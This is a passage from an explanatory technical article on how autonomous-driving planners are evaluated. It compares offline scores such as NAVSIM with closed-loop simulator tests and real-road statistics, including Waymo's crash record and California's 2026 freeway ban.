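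Design Y could be a planner trained in closed loop, like the two better openpilot policies, or a rule-based one, like IDM. Its plans match the human driver's less closely, but it handles its own errors better. Adding data or parameters to either design can improve both the prediction and driving scores, because a model that recognises the road better also predicts and steers better. Changing the training method or the inputs can improve one score and worsen the other, as adding past positions did for the car in Grand Theft Auto V.

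Even within a family of models, the relation between offline loss and driving performance is known to hold only for the kinds of change that have been tested. Waymo's result supports using offline loss to judge a larger version of the same model. If the next version also has a new loss function or a different rule for choosing a plan, the relation may no longer hold.

### What a correlation says about one model

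A correlation measures how well one score predicts differences in another across a group of models. It doesn't measure how safe those models are. If every model in a study crashed ten times as often, the correlation between error and crash rate would be the same. A metric could therefore rank the models perfectly even if none were safe enough for public roads.

The correlation also leaves a wide margin of error when MSE is used to predict a single model's success rate. If success rates in a group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a prediction based on MSE would still typically be off by about 18 points with a correlation of 0.39, and by about 13 points with 0.77, the highest figure in the 2018 study. MSE can therefore help researchers choose which of 45 networks to test first, but it is too imprecise to determine whether one of them should be allowed to drive.

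Developers can study a single model by comparing its offline and closed-loop results in many situations. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) did this in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* for two public steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, using 50 random scenarios in a commercial simulator. They considered an offline result acceptable if the average steering error was below 2.5°, and a closed-loop result acceptable if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane centre.

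| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Acceptable offline only | 22 | 17 |
| Acceptable in closed loop only | 0 | 0 |
| Unacceptable in both tests | 24 | 24 |

Autumn passed 26 scenarios offline but failed 22 of them in closed loop. In one scenario where the two tests disagreed, the offline steering error was below 1° in every frame, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre when it drove the same scenario in closed loop.

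A high offline error was a more reliable warning, because both networks failed in closed loop in all 24 scenarios where their offline error was unacceptable. This is weak evidence for Autumn, which failed 46 of the 50 scenarios overall. If its offline and closed-loop results were unrelated, it would still have a 6% chance of failing all 24. For Chauffeur, which failed 41 of the 50, the chance would be about 1 in 800. Both networks were trained on real video but tested in a simulator, which may have made them fail more often than they would on a real road.

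In a longer version of the study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues looked for types of situation where the cheaper offline test would be enough. They found none where it identified safety violations as accurately as the closed-loop test, so they could not use offline results to reduce closed-loop testing.

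## Offline scores that simulate the consequences of a plan

Nearly all the offline scores compared so far, including uncertainty-weighted error, measure how far a prediction is from what the driver did. If a recording comes with a map and the positions of other road users, developers can instead run a short simulation of the car following the predicted path to see what it would have hit. Guan and colleagues describe the field moving towards such simulations, tests on rare situations, and scores based on human preferences.

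### NAVSIM step by step

The best-known simulation of this kind is NAVSIM, the source of several planner scores in earlier sections. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. The planner receives real sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive, with up to 1.5 seconds of history. It also receives the car's speed and acceleration and a command to go left, straight or right.
2. It outputs one path for the next four seconds and gets no further input.
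3. A simulated controller steers a simple model of the car along this path, ten times a second. The simulation is a view from above, in which other road users are boxes that repeat their recorded motion whatever the car does.
4. Software rates the result on five checks, each from 0 to 1, and combines them into one score.

The checks are:

- **No at-fault collision (NC)** is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Some collisions don't count, for example when another vehicle runs into the car while it is standing still.
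- **Drivable area compliance (DAC)** is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- **Time to collision (TTC)** is 0 if the car is ever so close to another road user that keeping its speed and heading would soon cause a collision.
- **Comfort (C)** depends on whether acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within fixed limits.
- **Ego progress (EP)** is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely have covered.

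The score for one scene is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

and the benchmark reports the average over all scenes, usually multiplied by 100. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, hitting a pedestrian or leaving the road gives a score of 0 however smooth the plan is. The exact weights in the brackets seem to matter less. In NAVSIM's 2024 competition, the top three entries would have kept their places with equal weights.

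The recorded human drives score 94.8 on the test scenes. They lose points almost entirely on progress, where they average 87.5%, because PDM-Closed could often have driven further in the same four seconds.

### Three ways past a car

Suppose the recorded driver is travelling at 8 metres per second when a car edges out of a driveway on the right. The driver passes its bumper with 30 centimetres to spare and covers 32 metres in four seconds. PDM-Closed could have covered 40. Here are three invented plans for the same scene:

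| Plan | Average displacement error | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves into the empty left lane | 2.4 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Copies the driver, but ends up 40 cm further right | 0.3 m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Stops before the driveway | 9.5 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The second plan has by far the lowest displacement error, and it is the only one that hits the car. Its weighted average would be (0 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.5, but the collision reduces the score to 0. The first plan scores as well as the driver because NAVSIM does not compare it with the driver's path. The score therefore avoids two of the assumptions behind validation error, that the expert's action is the only good one and that distance from it measures harm.

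NAVSIM also gives less credit for copying past motion, mainly because of how its scenes were chosen. On unfiltered recordings, a program that keeps the car's speed and heading constant scored 79, compared with 91 for the human drivers. The NAVSIM team removed the scenes where this program scored above 80, and those where the human scored below 80, which often had faulty labels. On the remaining test scenes, the program scores only 21. A small network that receives the car's motion and the command, but no images, scores 66, while the camera-based planners in the original comparison scored about 84. A planner without cameras can still get most of the points, as Löwens and colleagues also found with DrivoR, but it no longer matches a camera-based planner.

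The team also ran 151 planners in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. For each of the five types of planner, the new score correlated better with closed-loop results than nuPlan's displacement-based score did. The team still cautions that a planner with a high NAVSIM score may do badly in closed loop, and recommends using a closed-loop simulator as well. Small differences in score between planners also mean little, because retraining the same network changed its score by about half a point.

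### Views from beside the driver's path

In the first version of NAVSIM, every plan starts exactly where the human driver was. A planner with the wrong-sign fault from the lane-keeping example could score well because it would never have to plan from half a metre off-centre.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues added a second stage to test this in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025). They reconstructed each street in three dimensions and rendered camera views around the place the driver reached four seconds later. The views are 5 metres apart along the road and 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres on either side. The planner makes a new four-second plan from each view. All the images are rendered before the test, so no renderer has to run alongside the planner.

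A view counts more if it is close to where the planner's first plan ended. With a distance d between the two, in metres, its weight is

w = exp(−d² / (2 × 0.1))

Software divides the weights by their sum, takes the weighted average of the second-stage scores, and multiplies it by the first-stage score.

Suppose a planner's first plan scores 0.9 and ends half a metre to the right of the driver. The view from that spot has a share of about 64%, and the views half a metre to either side have 18% each. If the planner scores 0.9 from the driver's position and from half a metre to the right, but leaves the road and scores 0 from a metre to the right, its second-stage score is 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.74 and its final score is 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.66. If its first plan had ended where the driver was, its final score would be about 0.81, because the view from a metre to the right would hardly count. The second stage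 thus penalises poor recovery mainly in places the planner is likely to reach.

The second version also changes the simulation and the formula. Other vehicles now follow the IDM rule, so they brake for the car ahead, though pedestrians still repeat their recorded motion. Driving the wrong way or running a red light now multiplies the score by a penalty factor, as a collision does. The weighted average now includes lane keeping and the consistency of successive plans. The planner is not penalized for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. This avoids penalizing a sensible detour into the oncoming lane, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could also hide real failures.

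Across 83 planners in nuPlan, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with the results of eight-second closed-loop runs, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage score. It therefore accounts for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, up from 70%. It needed an average of 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in closed loop. The planners received an exact map and the true positions of other road users, so the comparison does not test how well the score works for planners that rely on cameras.

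A separate check measured the effect of rendering flaws on a camera-based version of TransFuser. The model scored 62.3 with real images and 61.0 with rendered images from the same positions, but 44.2 from the displaced positions. Rendering flaws therefore explain little of the drop. Part of the drop could still come from harder traffic, because the displaced scenes start four seconds later.

A score labelled "NAVSIM v2" does not always include this second stage. Some papers apply the extended formula to the first version's scenes alone, which Cao and colleagues discourage. *SV-WAM* (2026), which presents a surround-view planner, reports separate results for those scenes and for the harder two-stage set. The difference can be large. DrivoR scores 90.1 with the extended formula on the original scenes and 54.5 on the two-stage set.

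### Rare situations and several rated paths

NAVSIM needs a labelled box for everything the car might hit, which is hard to provide for a flock of birds. It also scores a driver 0 for swerving partly off the road to avoid a falling scooter. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Waymo dataset for situations like these and has people judge the plans.

The team started with 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic rules and a language model picked out about 0.1% of it, and human reviewers kept roughly a third of that. The resulting 4,021 segments cover roadworks, animals, debris, emergency vehicles and other situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. This selection keeps common frames from outweighing rare ones in an average, at least for the kinds of rare situations the team searched for.

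For each segment, a model generated up to 64 possible paths. Trained raters then chose three, at least one of them good, and scored each out of 10. They took off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or poor progress. A planner's score depends on how close its path comes to any of the three. For a path with rating s, the score at a given moment is

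s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

where r is the distance from the rated path divided by a tolerance, computed separately for the forward and sideways directions, with the larger value counting. At 11 metres per second or more, the sideways tolerance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The planner gets the best of the three scores at each of these two moments, averaged, and never less than 4.

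Suppose there is a long traffic island ahead, and the raters gave 10 both to a path 2.5 metres to the left and to one 2.5 metres to the right. A planner that goes left scores 10 even if the recorded driver went right. A planner that heads for the middle scores 0.3 after three seconds and 4.1 after five. Its average is 2.2, which the lower limit raises to 4. This corrects the fault in squared error, which rated the crash best.

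The score can also misjudge plans. In the driveway scene, the plan that clips the car is only 40 centimetres from the driver's path, well within the tolerance at that speed, so it would score the same as the driver's path. A harmless plan that no rater considered gets 4, the same as a crash. Because the score counts only two moments, a plan that drives straight through a small box could score about 5 if both rated paths were back in the middle of the lane after five seconds.

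Xu and colleagues found that displacement error and the rating-based score were only loosely related across 19 submitted planners. One planner had one of the lowest average errors, 2.8 metres, but also one of the worst ratings. The raters' judgement is a more sensible standard than one driver's path, but the team did not test whether planners with higher rating-based scores also drive better in closed loop.

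### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues looked for that relation with NAVSIM. They collected published results for planners scored on both the first version of NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, and found eight with complete results.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision check (NC) | Progress (EP) | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
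| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

They measured agreement by rank correlation, which compares the order of the planners instead of their exact scores. Without ties, it is

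1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of planners and d is the difference between a planner's two ranks. A value of 1 means identical order. For the NAVSIM score and the driving score, the squared differences add up to 8, which gives 1 − 48/504 = 0.90.

Wang and colleagues compared displacement error with driving performance across seven planners and reported a rank correlation of −0.36. However, the squared rank differences from the values they list add up to 64, which gives a correlation of 1 − 384/336 = −0.14. A negative correlation would be desirable, since lower error should go with better driving, but neither figure is reliably different from zero.

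Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress predicted closed-loop driving best, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The collision check reached only 0.45, but all eight planners pass it in 97.8% to 99.5% of scenes, so its scores vary too little to predict much. Its low correlation therefore doesn't mean that collisions matter less than progress. Excluding one planner, SafeDrive, raises the correlation to 0.67 for the collision check and 0.89 for progress.

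SafeDrive has the best results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it falls from third place on NAVSIM to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which barely affects the score of a four-second plan but can lead to slow-driving penalties and missed time limits over a whole route. This explanation is doubtful because, in their own data, SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both drove better in closed loop. The driving scores also come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately and has a longer time limit.

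The correlation of 0.90 comes from only eight planners, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Most of the closed-loop results are from single runs, and repeating a run with a different random seed can change the driving score by about 5 points, more than the gap between some neighbouring planners in the table. The planners also differ in network size, sensors and training data, so the result does not show what happens when a team improves one planner's NAVSIM score. Wang and colleagues also cannot rule out that some planners used a different network or different training data on each benchmark. The correlation may therefore show only that good designs tend to do well on both benchmarks, not that one network's offline score predicts how that network will drive.

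### High scores and failed turns

The second claim did poorly in a direct test. In *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues tested planners on junction turns in three closed-loop simulators built from real recordings. Four of the released planners they tested had scores for both versions of NAVSIM. The table shows each planner's score on the first version and the percentage of turns it completed.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim turns | Odyssey turns | HUGSIM turns |
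|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On NAVSIM's own turns, 86% to 95% of these planners' paths passed a strict test. The same planners completed only 9% to 68% of turns in closed loop, even though the test there was more lenient and did not count crossing a lane marking or running a red light as a failure.

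Some of the gap comes from the planners' unfamiliarity with the simulators. The planner garage had trained in AlpaSim, which helps explain its lead there. But DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage completed 87% to 91% of equally long straight stretches on Odyssey, so the rendered images alone did not stop them from driving. The NAVSIM ranking did not predict the planners' order on any of the three simulators, although four planners are too few for a reliable correlation. The tests of Lao Siji found a similar mismatch, with DrivoR first on NAVSIM but scoring only 0.349 in AlpaSim, where garage scored 0.774.

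These planners' NAVSIM scores also lie within about 5 points of each other, while the scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison span 10. NAVSIM may therefore separate weak planners from good ones but be of little use for choosing among the best.

### Effects that four seconds cannot show

In the first version of NAVSIM, other vehicles follow their recorded paths and do not react to the car. A plan that changes lanes just in front of a faster vehicle gets full marks if the two never overlap and the time to collision stays long enough, although a real driver might have braked hard or swerved. A sensible merge can also count as a collision because the recorded vehicle doesn't make room. The second version reduces this problem, but its vehicles keep strictly to the middle of their lanes and never swerve.

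These scores also miss errors that build up after the plan ends. *BLUE* (2026), which presents a language-based planner, notes this limitation when reporting its own NAVSIM results. A plan that covers 5% less distance than it safely could loses only 5 × 0.05/12, or about 2 points out of 100. Wang and colleagues describe how repeatedly falling short in this way could make a car miss a green light, wait through the red phase and run out of time. They did not measure how often this happens. The speed bias that Zhu and colleagues measured is another error that builds up after the plan ends.

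Even the second version never gives the planner a view that results from its own plan. The views surround the human driver's position, and their headings and motion histories come from other human drives. Gao and colleagues measured how much this can matter for garage. When it planned from the human driver's positions inside junctions, its path two seconds ahead was more than a metre from the human path in 2% to 3% of frames. When it planned from positions it had driven to itself, the figure was 12%.

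Training on the score creates a further risk. Yang and colleagues list both NAVSIM scores among the rewards that researchers now use in reinforcement learning. A planner trained this way can learn to do well on the specific checks in the formula, so a high score becomes weaker evidence about everything the formula leaves out. When Zhu and colleagues trained their planner on a similar offline score, the score rose but closed-loop success fell.

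## Closed-loop tests and the evidence a safety claim needs

Unlike both versions of NAVSIM, a closed-loop test gives the planner camera views from wherever its own driving has taken the car. After each step of a simulated run, a mathematical model of the car computes its new position, and the simulator moves the other road users and renders the next images. The run ends when the car reaches its goal, crashes, strays too far from the route or runs out of time.

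In a simulator, the images, the car's physics and the other drivers are all imitations, and a flaw in any of them can cause a simulated crash or prevent one.

### Game engines, reconstructed streets and real roads

CARLA builds its towns from three-dimensional models, as a video game does. Developers can put a stopped lorry or a running child wherever they like, but the images look artificial. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced *Bench2Drive*, now a standard CARLA test. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 situations (*PlanT 2.0*, 2025). A route counts as a success only if the driving score is perfect. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) points out that the test towns also appear in the models' training data.

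Short routes make it easy to see what went wrong, but they can end before a slow fault shows. The wrong-sign car in the lane-keeping example needed about 220 metres to start leaving its lane. It would pass a 150-metre test, because it would be only 30 centimetres off-centre at the end.

Simulators built from real recordings have more realistic images. Gao and colleagues describe three of them in *LaWanle*:

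| Simulator | Scenes | Length of a run | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM | 436 | up to 100 s | 81% of scenes have added vehicles, some of which aim for the car |
| AlpaSim | 433 | 20 s | repeats its recorded motion |
| Odyssey | 100 | up to 100 s | repeats its recorded motion |

The images are still imperfect, especially away from the recorded path. A planner may also need views from different camera positions than those used in the recording. Software can rotate the available views to fit, but this leaves parts of the picture missing. For the planner UniAD, up to 62% of a rear view on Odyssey was black.

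Zhu and colleagues ran their closed-loop tests in a different kind of simulator, where a video-generating model produces each new camera image. The simulator can show the street from places no camera visited, but those views are only the model's predictions.

The way a simulator models other drivers can by itself determine the result of a test. Suppose the car changes lanes 10 metres ahead of a vehicle that is 5 metres per second faster. If that vehicle repeats its recorded motion, it hits the car after two seconds. If the simulated driver reacts after one second, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared is enough to avoid a crash. On a real road, the outcome would depend on how attentive the other driver was. In AlpaSim, recorded traffic often hits cars driven by cautious planners from behind because it does not slow down for them.

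Added traffic can distort scores too. A replay of the recorded human drives scores 0.88 in HUGSIM scenes without added vehicles and 0.15 in scenes with them. The drop shows how much the score depends on the added vehicles. The 0.15 does not measure human skill, because the replay cannot brake or swerve.

Guan and colleagues list real-world closed-loop testing as a separate kind of evaluation. On a test track, the cameras, brakes and tyres are real, and engineers can repeat a dangerous situation with a soft dummy in place of a pedestrian. However, they can stage only situations they have thought of, and each run takes time. Supervised driving on public roads adds real traffic and situations nobody planned, but the safety driver takes over before anyone finds out whether the car would have crashed. A nervous safety driver also intervenes more often than a relaxed one with the same software.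 Most rare situations will not come up during these drives.

### Running the same test twice

Repeating a closed-loop test can give a different result. CARLA's traffic has random elements, so in *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) averaged each model's results over three random seeds. In HUGSIM, Gao and colleagues found that results varied because the controller stopped calculating after 0.05 seconds of real time, so the car could drive differently when the computer was busy. After they fixed this, repeated runs gave identical results.

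A test that gives identical results every time is convenient for finding faults, but running it a hundred times provides no more evidence than running it once. To learn more, testers have to change something, such as the place, the traffic or the starting position.

The controller also affects test results, as it did for VaVAM. When Gao and colleagues gave Odyssey a controller like AlpaSim's, their own planner passed only 6 of 12 turns that it had previously driven cleanly.

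### Why leading planners fail simple turns

Two planners with the same HUGSIM score can differ considerably in a skill as basic as turning a corner. The planners garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46, but WA-JEPA passes a third more turns. Failed turns account for only about a tenth of the points the two planners lose, because most scenes test how they react to added vehicles.

Gao and colleagues therefore tested turns separately. They took 269 left and right turns of about 90° from the three simulators, all of which the human driver in the recording had made. The car passed if it got from 20 metres before the junction to 5 metres beyond it without leaving the road, causing a collision, missing the turn or stalling.

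The six released planners the team tested passed 36% of the turns on average. The table shows the HUGSIM results as percentages of scored runs, and includes a seventh planner that the team trained.

| Planner | Passed | Left the road | Caused a collision | Missed the turn | Stalled | Never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 68 | 6 | 3 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| UniAD | 57 | 36 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
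| DrivoR | 54 | 14 | 6 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| garage | 51 | 22 | 5 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| The team's planner | 47 | 45 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoVLA | 42 | 43 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 42 | 17 | 2 | 6 | 30 | 3 |

AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 have the same pass rate, but AutoVLA usually fails by leaving the road, while Alpamayo 1.5 usually fails by standing still. That difference matters more for safety than most differences in the first column.

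Results also varied between simulators. UniAD passed 57% of turns on HUGSIM but fewer than 10% on each of the other two. Planners did best on the simulator their developers had used to train or test them, passing an average of 64% of turns there and 36% on the others.

To find the cause, the team ran each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. They moved the car half a metre to either side, rotated it by 3° either way, changed its speed by 1 metre per second, or started it further back. AutoVLA passed from some starts and failed from others on 69% of turns, and the other planners did so on 23% to 41%.

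Most planners had largely corrected the changes in heading and speed before the junction. Ten metres before it, four in five cars were within 2° of the heading of cars that went on to pass, but two in five of that group still failed. The difference between failed and successful runs appeared inside the junction. The team paired failed runs with successful ones on the same turn. The failed car was further off the human driver's heading in about half of the pairs before the junction, and in 82% of them five metres into it.

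Two experiments support heading error as a cause:

- The team rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to turns that a planner normally passed. This made garage fail 3 of 17 turns, the team's planner 5 of 27 and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs.
- On failed turns, the team rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by 1° or 2°. This rescued 36 of 71 turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions rescued 3.

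On a straight road, most of the planners steer back when the car drifts. At a junction, they correct too little, and the error grows until the car cuts the corner or runs wide. The first two planners failed when the rotation pointed them towards the inside of the turn, while WA-JEPA failed when the rotation pointed it outwards. The team tested late turn commands, inaccurate routes, infrequent planning and flaws in the images, but none of these explained the failures. The team did not find out what inside the planners makes the correction too small.

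Like Lao Siji, the team's planner started as openpilot's lane-keeping model. Training on human recordings raised its pass rate on AlpaSim from 19% to 51%, and rounds of DAgger raised that to 76%. The team then added recovery data from junctions where it had pushed the car off its line. With these data, the planner drove 23 of 27 turns cleanly after an artificial push, while a version trained for just as long without them managed 14. But it was no better at turns without a push, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower, so testing it only with artificial pushes would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

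### Aiming tests at a rare situation

Varying the car's starting position and speed is also a good way to test how a model handles a lane split. A developer could build one in a simulator and start the car from five positions across the lane at three speeds, first with a traffic island and then with a fallen box, for a total of 30 runs. The developer would record whether the car passed on the left, passed on the right, stopped or hit the obstacle in each run.

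The start in the middle of the lane is essential because even a policy trained on squared error may pass the obstacle when it starts half a metre to one side, by following the drivers who passed on that side. If it passes from all four off-centre positions but hits the obstacle every time from the middle, its success rate is 24 in 30, or 80%. Adding 970 ordinary runs that all succeed raises the rate to 99.4%. Only a separate report for lane splits, broken down by starting position, shows that the policy crashes every time it starts from the middle.

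Gerstenecker and colleagues used a similar idea to test whether models had memorised CARLA's standard situations. They built 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but the second changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or a familiar obstacle with an unfamiliar one. Since everything else is equal, a drop in success on the second route is due to that change.

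| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85% | 58% |
| SimLingo | 79% | 55% |
| TransFuser++ | 79% | 61% |
| HiP-AD | 71% | 57% |
| Rule-based program | 97% | 95% |

The team had extended the rule-based program to handle the new situations, so the program's result shows that the routes are drivable, but not that hand-written rules handle unexpected situations better.

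The worst cases are again much worse than the averages. In one situation, a wall blocks the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. All four learned models in the table fell from nearly perfect scores to zero. Even TransFuser++ did not react to the wall, although it has a laser scanner, which measures distance and so should distinguish a picture of a road from a real one. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that results from CARLA apply directly to real roads.

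### Sampling rare crashes and correcting the count

A test full of dangerous situations finds faults quickly, but its crash rate does not directly measure the risk in ordinary traffic. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues described a way to find faults quickly and still estimate that risk. They simulated dangerous traffic more often than it occurs, then corrected the estimate for the difference.

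Let x stand for everything that varies between simulated drives, such as the other cars' positions and speeds. In ordinary traffic, x has probability p₀(x). The tester draws N drives from a different distribution q(x), which favours danger, and calculates

estimated crash rate = (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) · p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. A situation that comes up 5,000 times too often in the test counts only 1/5,000 as much, so on average the estimate equals the true rate.

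Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 drives, and the planner crashes in half of those cases. The true crash rate is 1 in 20,000, so 1,000 ordinary simulations have about a 5% chance of producing even one crash. If the tester makes the other car cut in on half of the drives instead, about 250 of the 1,000 runs end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the true cut-in rate divided by the simulated rate, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

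Testers seldom know in advance which situations are dangerous, so O'Kelly and colleagues had software search for them. In each round, it simulated traffic, kept the runs that came closest to a collision, and shifted the sampling distribution q towards similar traffic. On a simulated motorway, this was 2 to 20 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

The method can fail badly if q misses a type of crash. In the example, an ordinary drive has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected crash among the 500 ordinary drives would add 2/1,000 to the estimate and make it 41 times as high. If no such crash occurs, the estimate looks precise but may be far too low. The estimate also depends on p₀. If cars really cut in once per 1,000 drives, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, however many simulations the tester runs.

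### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a car completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

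p ≈ 3/n

Each driving test in the 2018 study of 45 networks had 25 trips. A network that completed all 25 could still have a failure rate as high as 11.3%, at 95% confidence. Bench2Drive has only five routes per situation, so a model that completes all five could still have a failure rate as high as 45%. Lowering this upper bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

This calculation requires independent runs, and simulated runs often aren't independent. WA-JEPA's 68% on HUGSIM comes from 677 scored runs, which would put the true rate within about 3.5 percentage points of that figure if they were independent. But the runs used only 22 locations, so Gao and colleagues give a range of 51% to 83%, about as wide as 33 independent runs would give.

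The rule also works for distance. A car that averages r failures per mile has a probability of e^(−rm) of driving m miles without one, and this probability is 0.05 when r ≈ 3/m. NVIDIA's test car drove ten miles on the Garden State Parkway without an intervention, which is therefore compatible with an average of one intervention every 3.3 miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report they wrote for the RAND Corporation in 2016. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, it would have to drive

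3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. That would only show that the cars are no deadlier than the average driver. To show that they are ten times safer would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo had driven nearly that distance, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver by June 2026. This does not complete Kalra and Paddock's test, because Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries instead of counting them separately. The comparison relies mainly on injuries, which are far more common than deaths, so a clear result comes sooner.

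Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about 182 such crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Because there were this many crashes, the uncertainty due to chance is small, with a range of roughly 80% to 85%. The reduction for crashes with serious injuries or deaths is 95%, but that figure is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

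Police never hear of many minor injury crashes between human drivers, so for this comparison Waymo raised the human rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo's cars would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which used about 50 million miles of driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

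This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate, but weaker evidence about the current software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that both the software and the vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven with earlier versions.

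On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that on 6 November another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities.

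CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes similar earlier incidents in April and May, after which Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Waymo gradually resumed the rides from late July, and in November its cars again drove into a closure. The news reports give no technical cause, so the incidents are not evidence against regression models in particular.

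The crash figures and the ban are consistent. Driving into a closure without hitting anyone does not count as an injury crash, even if workers were standing a few metres away. The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison also exclude freeways. Ten more injury crashes in construction zones would lower the overall reduction only from 82% to 81%.

California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Millions more miles on ordinary streets would do little to show this. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a mistake, all with the software it intends to use.
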